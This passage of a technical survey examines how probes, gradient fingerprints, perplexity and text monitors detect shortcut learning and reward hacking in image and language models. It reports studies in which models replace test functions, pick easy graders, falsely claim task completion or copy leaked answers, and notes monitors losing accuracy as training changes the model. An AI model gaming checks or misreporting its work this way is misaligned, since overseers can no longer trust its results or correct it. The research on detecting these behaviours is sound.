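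2. Choose a weight vector w and a constant b so that p = σ(w·h + b) is as close as possible to 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds. The function σ turns any number into a probability.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on new photographs.

High accuracy in step 3 means that a weighted sum of the activations separates the two types of bird, but the later layers may not compute anything like that sum.

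If the probe's answer is "waterbird" and the network's is "landbird", the network may not be using information it has. But the probe may also have learned something other than the type of bird. The simplest control for this is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. Its accuracy on new examples should then fall to chance. If it doesn't, the evaluation has a flaw, such as examples that appear in both the training and test sets.

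Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a stricter test, the *control task*. To test a probe that identifies parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which word has which label. If it scores almost as well on the control task as on the real one, its accuracy on the real task may also come from memorisation.

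Neither control detects a probe that has learned a real but irrelevant difference between hacked and honest answers. If hacked answers are shorter, for example, a probe can score well by picking up on length. Researchers can test for this by checking how well length alone predicts the label.

### When the answer ignores the core feature

The best-known disagreement of this kind comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who trained image networks on stacked pictures with a handwritten digit on top as the spurious feature. They then trained a probe on the last convolutional layer to identify the bottom picture. The probe's training images contained matching and mismatched halves in equal numbers, because otherwise the probe, too, could have scored well by using the digit.

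When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network scored 0% on the worst group. The probe could still tell a coat from a dress, or a handwritten 7 from a 9, with high accuracy, but it was less accurate on photographs of cars and trucks, the hardest of the three versions. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, the probe identified all three kinds of bottom picture almost as well as a network trained without the digits.

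On Waterbirds, the network's score for each class was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which explains the disagreement. Suppose a duck adds 2 to the "waterbird" score and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network answers "landbird", even though the duck's contribution favors the correct answer and a probe can recover it.

If the last layer merely weights good features badly, replacing it should help. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the rest of the network and trained a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on a hair-colour task where gender was the spurious feature. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both.

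Retraining only the last layer has limits. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard image network classified images by shape in 21.4% of cases. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

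The comparison needs labelled images where bird and background conflict. As with Monin's forecaster, a developer who has such images could measure accuracy on them without a probe. But the probe can also show whether the network lacks the core feature or gives it too little weight.

### When there is nothing for the probe to find

A network that relies on a shortcut may never learn the core feature, in which case the probe and the answer won't disagree. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies this case in a small artificial task. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, so neither number alone predicts the label. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a small share λ of examples.

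Early in a two-layer network's training, the weights for both features grow roughly in proportion to their current size. The spurious feature also gets a constant push about √d times larger, so it soon dominates. In the second phase, the network already classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin. Those examples contribute little to the gradient, so the core feature's growth slows exponentially as the margin widens.

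LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the examples that fit the correlation and to 0% on the exceptions. This happens with about as much training as the network would need to learn the core rule if the spurious feature were absent.

The theorem is about the weights the network learns, and no probe was trained. Even random weights can preserve some information about the input, so a probe might still recover part of the core rule. But it would then be using information that was available before training, which is a reason to run the same probe on an untrained network as a further control.

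With a larger share of exceptions, the outcome changes. In simulations, the spurious weights grew and then shrank, and at around step 500 several neurons turned to the core feature. The network split into separate groups of neurons for the two features, which is the situation that last-layer retraining needs. For a simplified model with one neuron, the core feature overtakes the spurious one at time

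τ\* = log(√γ\* / s₀) / (2λ(1−λ)γ\*), where γ\* = log((1−λ)/λ)

Here s₀ is the starting size of the core weights, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With s₀ = 0.01, the crossing comes at a time of about 13 if 10% of examples are exceptions, 59 if 1% are, and 404 if 0.1% are.

This makes the disagreement less useful as an early warning. A network trained from scratch on such a task learns the shortcut first, and the probe and the answer can disagree only once the core feature has grown. The disagreement would therefore appear after the shortcut, with a longer delay when there are fewer exceptions. A pretrained network may contain the core feature from the start, as the Waterbirds networks probably did, so the disagreement could appear as soon as the answers begin to follow the background.

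### Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

The probes described so far need labels for the core feature and examples where the shortcut fails. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, start from the network's own mistakes instead. They take held-out images that the network classifies confidently. For the class "waterbird", they collect the waterbirds it classifies correctly and the landbirds it mistakes for waterbirds. The two sets have different labels, but the network gives them the same answer, so whatever their activations share may be a shortcut.

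To find it, they search for a small number of directions in the space of activations. The part of each image's activations that lies along these directions must be enough for the last layer to answer "waterbird" for both sets, and it must stay close to the full activations. If the misclassified landbirds were mostly photographed over water, the directions should encode water. Zheng and colleagues then retrain the last layer to minimise

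λ · (loss on the full activations) / (loss on the shortcut part alone)

where λ is now just a constant. The ratio is small if the network classifies the images correctly and cannot do so from the shortcut part.

The method doesn't require anyone to name or label the background, but it does need images on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, because it learns from those mistakes. It also assumes that what the two sets share is irrelevant to the class. A landbird that looks like a duck will also be in the mistaken set, so the directions may encode some of the features that identify a duck. This could be common, since Agarwal and colleagues found that many of CLIP's errors were confusions between similar animals.

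### Probes for reward hacking

In reward hacking, the probe is usually built to detect the shortcut itself, so the disagreement to watch for is a high probe score on an answer that reads as honest work. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) describes such a monitor for three open language models with seven or eight billion parameters.

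They fine-tuned each model twice, using *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that leave the original ones unchanged. One adapter learned from ordinary instructions and the other from *School of Reward Hacks*, a collection of responses that exploit the way a task is scored. The monitor then processes the activations at every token:

- A *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a long list, converts them into features.
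- A linear classifier turns a compressed version of those features into a probability that they came from the hacking adapter.
- The monitor averages this probability over the tokens and over the last four layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on adapters the classifier had not seen, trained on mixtures of the two data sets. The table gives F1 scores, with GPT-4o's judgment of the written answer as the ground truth.

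| Share of hacking examples in fine-tuning | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are good, but they can't show that the activations reveal more than the text does. GPT-4o's reading of the text is the standard, so a hack that the monitor caught and GPT-4o missed would count as an error. The classifier's training labels are also a concern because they record which adapter produced the activations, and the two adapters may differ in style as well as in honesty.

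When the models reasoned before answering, the timing of the signal varied by model. In Llama, the hacking probability was high early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late for adapters with 5% or 10% hacking data and was more even for the others. A monitor that checks only the first hundred tokens could work on Llama but miss much of the signal in Qwen.

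### A high score without a hack

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, moved the same monitor to agents that act step by step. Their main environment is a text-based household simulation, to which they added actions such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task is complete. A hack is now an action that the environment records, so the labels no longer depend on another model's opinion. These are the results for Qwen:

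| Share of hacking examples in fine-tuning | Mean hacking score from activations | Steps on which the agent chose the easy grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.495 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 22.5% |
| 100% | 0.966 | 1.0% |

The paper also gives an overall exploit rate of 45% for the 50% mixture. That figure seems to count the same actions under two headings, because only 184 of the 7,322 steps in the whole experiment are labeled as exploits. That count fits the lower figures in the table.

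The adapter with the highest score hardly ever hacked. Falcon's fully hacked adapter is an even clearer case, with a mean score of 0.999 and no exploit actions. The score apparently reflects the kind of data the model was fine-tuned on, which is a poor guide to what the model will do at a given step.

Wilhelm and Kao then tried to predict whether the next action would be bad. They measured average precision, which for a random ranking equals the share of positive cases. Bad actions of any kind followed 53% of steps, so the baseline was 0.53. Activation scores alone improved on it by 0.020, compared with 0.102 for the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Combining both with context, such as the previous action and the available options, increased the improvement to 0.164.

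For explicit exploits, context made less difference. Activation scores alone had an AUROC of 0.769, compared with 0.756 for the full combination. Flagging the riskiest 20% of steps caught 68% of the exploits with activation scores alone and 60% with the full combination. But about three quarters of all exploits came from the 50% mixture adapter, so a forecaster could do fairly well just by recognising it. For that adapter alone, activation scores reached an AUROC of 0.834 at the most favourable setting for reasoning length, but this was based on only 39 exploits.

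There is also some evidence that the activations affect behaviour. Subtracting the direction associated with hacking reduced the agents' unearned reward in selected tests on the mixed adapters. This is stronger evidence than decoding provides, but the effect did not appear in every setting.

### Gradients instead of activations

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, start from the gradient for a response, which gives the change in weights that would make the model more likely to write the same response again. Their hypothesis is that copying a leaked answer and solving the problem call for different changes, even when the written reasoning looks similar. Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

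1. Choose the five layers that change the activations most, and attach small adapters to them.
2. For each prompt and response, compute the gradient of the response's negative log-likelihood with respect to the adapter weights.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random matrix and scale it to length 1. This is the response's fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
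5. Have a strong language model read the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and judge which cluster contains the hacks.

They tested it on maths and programming problems with leaked answers, using the counterfactual test with a wrong hint to label the responses. F1 on the programming problems was around 0.8. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.1, and TRACE, the method of Wang, Joshi and colleagues that shortens the reasoning, about 0.6. For maths they also compared GRIFT with simpler uses of the same model:

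| Training step | GRIFT | Activations, clustered | Text embeddings, clustered | Linear probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The probe did worse than clustering on the same activations, which is surprising because the probe was trained with labels and the clustering used none. Its low score may be due to how it was trained, so it is weak evidence against probes in general.

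The collapse at step 20 has a clearer cause. The clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size, but by then 92% of the responses were hacks, so its two groups no longer matched hacks and honest answers. The same should happen at the start of hacking, when 2% of responses are hacks. The experiments cover the period in between, so a developer looking for the first signs of hacking would need a method that can find a small group of hacks.

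A third task used multiple-choice logic puzzles with no leak, and a correct answer with faulty reasoning counted as a hack. GRIFT's F1 on it was 0.83 at step 5, but a sample from the same step contains 226 hacks and 32 honest responses. If the test set had a similar mix and F1 treats hacks as the positive class, flagging every response as a hack would score higher, at 0.93.

The comparison with reading the reasoning is also uneven, because GRIFT used the much stronger GPT-5.3 to label its clusters, while the text monitor was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, or 32 billion for programming. Even GPT-5.3 overestimated how many responses were honest. In the programming experiment, it labeled 94–100% of the responses it read from the better cluster as honest, while the counterfactual test put the honest share at 55–59%. But GPT-5.3 only had to identify the better cluster, and it did so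 correctly, since the honest share in the other cluster was about 9%. GRIFT therefore uses both kinds of evidence, gradients to group the responses and text to interpret the groups.

Wang, Pham and colleagues also used GRIFT to choose responses for further training. On maths, accuracy without the leak rose from 30.5% to 37.1%. Choosing correct responses at random raised it only to 32.0%, while a model that never saw a leak scored 48.4%. The drawback is computation time, which averaged 2.8 minutes per response.

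### Does a probe beat reading the output?

An experiment from July 2026 tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to work out sums such as 25 − 12 − 18 from left to right. The grader had a planted bug that made it also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never gave that result, so training could not reinforce it. The experimenter then put the wrong value in the prompt as the answer from "a previous attempt", added an example that copied it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the share of answers that exploited the bug rose from 0 to 1, and true accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.

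The experimenter trained probes on the activations and compared them with simpler detectors, keeping the prompts for training and testing separate:

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe, averaged over the tokens of the answer | AUROC 0.998 |
| Probe, first few tokens of the answer | AUROC 0.996 |
| Probe, last token of the prompt | AUROC 0.565 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.54 |
| Size of the number in the answer | 0.98 |
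| The model's probability for its own output | 0.91 |
| Whether the answer matches the hint in the prompt | 100% correct |

The probe passed the shuffled-label control, so it had learned a real difference, but a simple comparison of two numbers did better. The probe also gave no early warning. The hacked answers were only a few tokens long, so the first few tokens already contained the copied number. Before the model began its answer, the probe was little better than guessing.

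A disguised hack would be a fairer test of what a probe can add. To encourage one, the experimenter changed the grader to require several lines of working but not check that they were correct. The model never learned to fake the working, and its true accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. This evidence comes from one very small model, one artificial task and one random seed per run. Larger models do write plausible reasoning around a leaked answer, as in the maths experiments above.

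String matching works only if someone already knows what the hack looks like, but the probe also required that knowledge, because it was trained on examples labelled as hacks. A probe trained on known hacks is worth using over string matching only if it catches other kinds of hack, or the same kind when the text hides it. The mixed adapters of Wilhelm and colleagues don't test this, because their hacking examples all came from the same collection. Anomaly detectors need no labelled hacks, but they have other problems.

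### Using the monitors during training

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared a probe with a text monitor in a more realistic setting, with three training runs for each arrangement. Qwen3-4B had to solve programming problems, and the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution. The model could define this function itself and so replace the real tests. It hacked 0.09% of the time before training, discovered this loophole within 80 to 100 steps, and hacked about 79% of the time afterwards.

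The probe used activations from the model before this training, together with labelled examples of hacked and honest responses. The text monitor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, which gave a one-digit verdict without reasoning first. When a monitor flagged a response, Wong and colleagues either subtracted a penalty from its reward or excluded it from the update.

With the penalty, the probe kept hacking at 0% in all three runs, although only about 80% of its verdicts during training were correct. A comparison monitor used the true labels with 10% of them flipped at random. It was 90% accurate, yet the model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The paper suggests that the probe may detect precursors of hacking. A simpler explanation is that the penalty works mainly when the monitor misses few hacks, whereas accuracy counts missed hacks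 and false alarms equally. The random flips left one hack in ten unpunished. The text monitor was only about 50% accurate, but it caught 85–95% of hacks and still gave some protection when used with the penalty.

Across all the runs, less accurate monitors were associated with worse programming ability at the end, presumably because their false alarms penalised good solutions. The probe did better than the text monitor on that measure. Excluding flagged responses was less effective at preventing hacking than penalising them. With exclusion, the model learned to hack in one of three runs with the probe and two of three with the text monitor.

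The probe outperformed the text monitor in this comparison, but the monitor was weak. The comparison also left out the simplest check, a text search for a definition of the test function. Every hack here defined that function, so the search would have caught them all, along with any correct solutions that also defined it. Wong and colleagues did not look separately at the responses on which the probe and the text monitor disagreed. Those responses would show most directly whether activations can be used to detect hacks that aren't visible in the text.

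A probe can also become less reliable as training changes the model. In the runs where the model learned to hack despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first and last ten steps. In one run with the text monitor, the responses became unusually long, and that monitor was less accurate on long responses. In one run with the probe, the model added unnecessary comments and misleading explanations to its code. These are only a few runs, and the changes may not be evasion. But the probe was fitted to the model before training, so its accuracy could decline even if nothing rewarded the model for evading the probe.

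## What do likelihood and confidence show when training rewards the wrong thing?

Likelihoods are easier to obtain than probe readings, because a language model computes them whenever it processes text. Researchers became interested in them as a sign of shortcut learning after a strange result in 2025. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open language model specialised in maths, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers. The model started with an accuracy of 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and improved with every reward they tried:

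| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer the model gave most often in 64 attempts before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Accuracy rose clearly within 50 steps, although the random reward took longer to have its full effect. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, mostly gained little or got worse when trained with the random, incorrect and format rewards.

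A model can't hack random rewards, because every response has the same chance of a reward. This leaves open what the training brought out in the model and whether its likelihoods reflect it.

### Why a coin toss can change a model

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem and compares their rewards. Response i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

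Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If a coin toss rewards four responses out of eight, those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. Over many groups, training should raise the likelihood of any kind of response as often as it lowers it.

Shao and colleagues think the pushes don't cancel out because of *clipping*, a safeguard that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85 and a limit of 20%. The upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops a push up, but it can stop a push down at 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and training can reach both. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to write. When Shao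 and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer brought a consistent gain, and individual runs improved or got worse by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They derive bounds on the clipping effect and conclude that it is too small to carry a learning signal. In their analysis, clipping mainly lowers the entropy of the model's outputs. This makes the model more confident, but lower entropy alone did not make it more accurate. If they are right, confidence can rise as a by-product of the training algorithm even when the answers are not improving.

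### Memory, formatting and code

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math's earlier training data included the test problems and their answers. To check, they gave the original model the first 60% of each problem and had it continue the text. The table shows how often it reproduced the rest of the problem word for word.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
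| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized answers, since most of these problems can't be solved without their second half. Recalling an answer is a shortcut because it works only on problems that were in the pretraining data.

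Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. The results of Shao and colleagues fit this pattern. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the AIME 2024 exam, but on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, only the correct reward added more than 4.5 points.

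The original model does much worse when its input is wrapped in the official chat template, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement from training only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several such papers, arguing that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model with a good prompt.

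Shao and colleagues favour another explanation, that training raised Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy largely by making it write code more often. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. Training with most of the rewards they tested raised the share of answers with code to around 90% within 15 steps. On average, 58% of the gain in accuracy came from problems where the model switched from prose to code. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

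Contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two saved versions of OLMo-2 on identical responses with identical random rewards, then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. One version came from the end of general pretraining, and the other had also seen 5 billion tokens of more selective, task-focused data. When the training responses were written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7.

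The most striking runs in that experiment, including one that went from 13.5% to 80%, are the best of 16, so the averages are a better guide. The later version may also have practised the same type of problem in its selective data, but it can't have memorised answers to problems that didn't yet exist. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes the cause as an open question. Contamination probably explains much of the large effect on MATH-500, but random rewards can evidently also bring out abilities the model has but rarely uses. A useful signal would have to distinguish these two cases, which accuracy on MATH-500 doesn't do.

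### The perplexity split

Yan and colleagues proposed a signal of shortcut learning that compares two perplexities. They measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity on the reference answer given the question, and on the full text, at steps 0, 50, 100 and 150 of training with incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, answer perplexity fell with each successive checkpoint while full-text perplexity rose. They call this the "Perplexity Paradox" and interpret it as a sign that the model had begun to retrieve stored answers at the expense of its general language ability.

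One control was to train Llama and OLMo the same way, and both perplexities rose in these models. The other was to test Qwen2.5-Math on LiveMathBench, which it had not memorised, and its answer perplexity stayed high. Qwen's accuracy there improved slightly, but the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the model was learning to present its answers properly.

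Yan and colleagues also repeated the test with truncated questions, before and after training. On MATH-500 questions that the model had answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, training made it much better at completing the text and giving the answer. The model did not clearly improve on LiveMathBench. The MATH-500 result supports the idea that training strengthened recall, but it is hard to reconcile with the rise in full-text perplexity, since a model that assigns a text lower probability should be worse at completing it. The completion result covers only the questions that improved, which may explain the discrepancy.

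### Looking for the retrieval inside the network

To locate the retrieval, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and checked whether the original then answered correctly. Copying the output of the MLPs (the blocks in each layer thought to store facts) restored far more accuracy than copying that of the attention heads. Accuracy stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. There was no comparable recovery in Llama.

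They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval and that later layers adapt to it. Patching alone doesn't single out those three layers, because copying earlier ones worked as well. Other measurements do point to them. For example, a linear probe was best at separating questions that the model had newly got right from those it could already answer at layer 20. The researchers also put the original MLP weights back into parts of the trained model, with these accuracies on the newly correct questions:

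| MLP weights | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| All layers reset except 18–22 | – | 46% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

Resetting layers 18–20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and less than half of the gain on MinervaMath. Keeping only layers 18–22 from the trained model produced no gain, so these layers depend on changes in other layers. The study did not reset three other layers for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the loss is specific to layers 18–20.

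A bigger problem, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that the original model correctly answered 78% of the MATH-500 questions in this test, even though these were supposed to be questions it got wrong. Many of its earlier failures must have been due to chance, formatting or some other difference in how the researchers ran the model. This casts doubt on Yan and colleagues' use of a switch from wrong to right as evidence of a leaked answer. Their use of MinervaMath is also doubtful, because Wu and colleagues found almost no sign that the model had memorised it. Yan and colleagues chose it because accuracy rose a lot there, but that rise is what they set out to explain.

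The most direct intervention was to scale individual MLP units. The ten units most relevant to a question were selected in each layer, partly by whether they promote the tokens of the correct answer. Weakening these units in layer 18 lowered accuracy on the contaminated sets by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. Scaling had no systematic effect on the clean set. This is some evidence that the units retrieve memorised answers, because units chosen for promoting the correct answer might otherwise be expected to affect accuracy on both kinds of set.

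Yan and colleagues turned this into an audit that could serve as a counterfactual test. A probe at layer 19 flags suspicious questions, and the model answers them again with 50 units at half strength. If the answer becomes wrong, they attribute the original success to the shortcut. The probe flagged 79 of 128 newly correct MATH-500 questions, and 19 of those 79 answers became wrong. It flagged almost nothing on four newer test sets. The audit therefore demonstrated a shortcut for only 15% of the newly correct answers. The other 85% may include both memorised answers that survived a mild intervention and answers the model worked out.

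A similar circuit appeared in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math. The newer Qwen3-8B also completed truncated questions from memory, but patching its middle layers did not restore accuracy in the same way. A detector based on particular layers would therefore have to be rebuilt for each model.

### What does the split add?

Yan and colleagues describe the rise in full-text perplexity as a loss of coherence on the prompt. The full text is nearly the same as the prompt if it contains only a question and a short answer. For example, if the perplexity of a 60-token question rises from 5 to 6 while that of a 3-token answer falls from 4 to 2, full-text perplexity rises from 4.9 to 5.7, almost entirely reflecting the question. But if the text also includes a worked solution, the rise could come from there. The formula in the paper covers only the answer, so it doesn't show whether the rise came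 from the prompt or from a solution.

Full-text perplexity also rose in Llama and OLMo, which showed no sign of the shortcut, so the rise seems to be a general effect of training on bad rewards. Only the fall in answer perplexity distinguishes Qwen. The disagreement between the two measures therefore adds little to answer perplexity alone.

The fall in answer perplexity is still informative. The rewards favoured wrong answers, so training did not directly push the model to assign correct answers a higher probability. With correct rewards, the same fall would be harder to interpret, because learning to solve the problems might also raise that probability. Yan and colleagues measured perplexity only at checkpoints trained with incorrect rewards. To use the split as a warning in ordinary training, a developer would also need to know how it behaves when the rewards are correct.

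Answer perplexity also requires the correct answers. That is less of a drawback here than it was for Monin's forecaster, because developers have the answers to their benchmarks and can't tell from accuracy whether the model recalled its answers or derived them. But the measure can only find shortcuts that lead to the correct answer, so it can't detect cases like Zhang and colleagues' multiple-of-5 grader.

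There is no evidence that the split comes early. The first reading after the start of training is at step 50, when most of the rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiment had already raised accuracy considerably. Readings every five steps might show that one change precedes the other, but with these checkpoints the lead time is unknown and could be zero. The truncated questions can detect contamination much earlier, because the model completes them from memory before reinforcement learning begins, so testing the original model seems more useful for this purpose than watching perplexity during training.

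Another inexpensive check is to train a second copy of the model with random rewards, which *Spurious Rewards* recommends as a routine control. If this copy improves nearly as much as the one trained with real rewards, the improvement from real rewards is weak evidence of new ability.

### Rising perplexity with stable accuracy

Yan and colleagues compare their result to *over-memorization*, which Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in ordinary supervised training. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B to imitate worked solutions to maths problems and tested it on new problems. With long training or a high learning rate, the perplexity of the reference solutions rose steeply while accuracy held steady. Perplexity was about four and a half times as high after ten passes through the data as after three, but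 accuracy was 76.4% after ten passes and 75.6% after three.

Most maths problems have several valid solutions but the reference contains only one, so a model that has memorised one way of writing solutions can assign the reference a very low probability and still reach the right answer. Yan and colleagues found a different split, in which the perplexity of the final answer fell. Both results involve memorisation and an unusual perplexity, but a detector built for one would not detect the other.

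Over-memorization did reduce accuracy somewhat. Adding a harmless opening sentence such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together" lowered average accuracy by 4.0 points after ten training passes and by 1.5 points after three. On six other maths and science test sets, average accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.1%, with about half of the fall coming from one set. These are small losses for such a large change in perplexity. On a set of hard science questions, perplexity rose about ninefold between the second and tenth pass, while accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.0%. An alarm based on the perplexity of reference solutions would therefore often go off when little is wrong.

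### Limiting drift on the prompt

If changes in how a model processes the prompt contribute to shortcut learning, preventing them should help. A 2026 paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, tests this with *prompt KL regularization*. At each token of the prompt, it compares the trained model's distribution p over the next token with the original model's distribution q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

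KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Training penalizes divergence on the prompt but not changes in the response. On three tasks where ordinary training led to hacking rates of up to 100%, the penalty kept the rates below 3%, and true accuracy was as good or better.

Two more experiments support the idea that the prompt matters. Steering the model's activations on the prompt gave a better combination of low hacking and high accuracy than steering them on the response. Swapping prompt activations between models could transfer hacking or reduce it. These results are stronger evidence than the perplexity curves because they come from interventions. They don't show that drift on the prompt would work as an early warning, though, since full-text perplexity also rose in the models that had no shortcut.

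The usual penalty applies to the response instead, and a proof in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows a limit of that approach. If training finds the best trade-off between reward r and a KL penalty of strength β, the probability of each response y to a prompt x is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the original model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two responses with the same reward get the same factor, so their ratio never changes. Suppose 8% of the original model's responses pass honestly and 2% pass by a hack. Hacks then make up a fifth of all passing responses, and they still do at every penalty strength. The penalty has no way to tell a hack from an honest solution that earns the same reward.

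A strong KL penalty can prevent hacking by preventing most learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained models on programming tasks where they could replace the test function. Without a penalty, the hacking rate reached 49.8%. A strong ordinary KL penalty suppressed hacking but left accuracy within three points of the original model's. A more targeted penalty also suppressed hacking, while keeping the accuracy gained in training.

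### When confidence rises and accuracy falls

In the experiments so far, accuracy rose or held steady. Training a model on its own agreement can have the opposite result. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the following procedure, which needs no correct answers:

1. Sample 32 responses to each problem from the current model.
2. Take the most common final answer as the label.
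3. Give a reward of 1 to each response with that answer and 0 to the others.
4. Update the model and repeat with new problems.

The reward in test-time reinforcement learning is a form of confidence, measured by how often a model's repeated answers agree. It works at first because common answers tend to be right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-3B and found that very common answers were mostly correct, rare ones were mostly wrong, and frequency was a poor guide to correctness for those in between.

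Agreement between a model's answers can't be trusted once training rewards it. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer to a problem 45% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. Training that rewards the most common answer pushes agreement from 45% towards 100%, while accuracy falls from 40% towards zero. If the right answer had started at 45%, agreement would have risen in the same way, but accuracy would have risen towards 100% too. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that the probability of the initially most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct.

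If training only made the model settle on its initial majority answer to each problem, its accuracy would approach that of majority voting, which is usually higher than the accuracy of single answers. Accuracy would collapse only if the model learned something worse, such as giving the same answer to every problem, which also earns the full reward.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way on three sets of maths problems. With two of the sets, the model reached about the same peak accuracy on other tests as a model trained with correct answers. With the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At 16 problems per step, the model had seen 6,400 to 9,600 of the set's 17,398 problems by the peak, so accuracy began to collapse within the first pass. With an easier set, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes.

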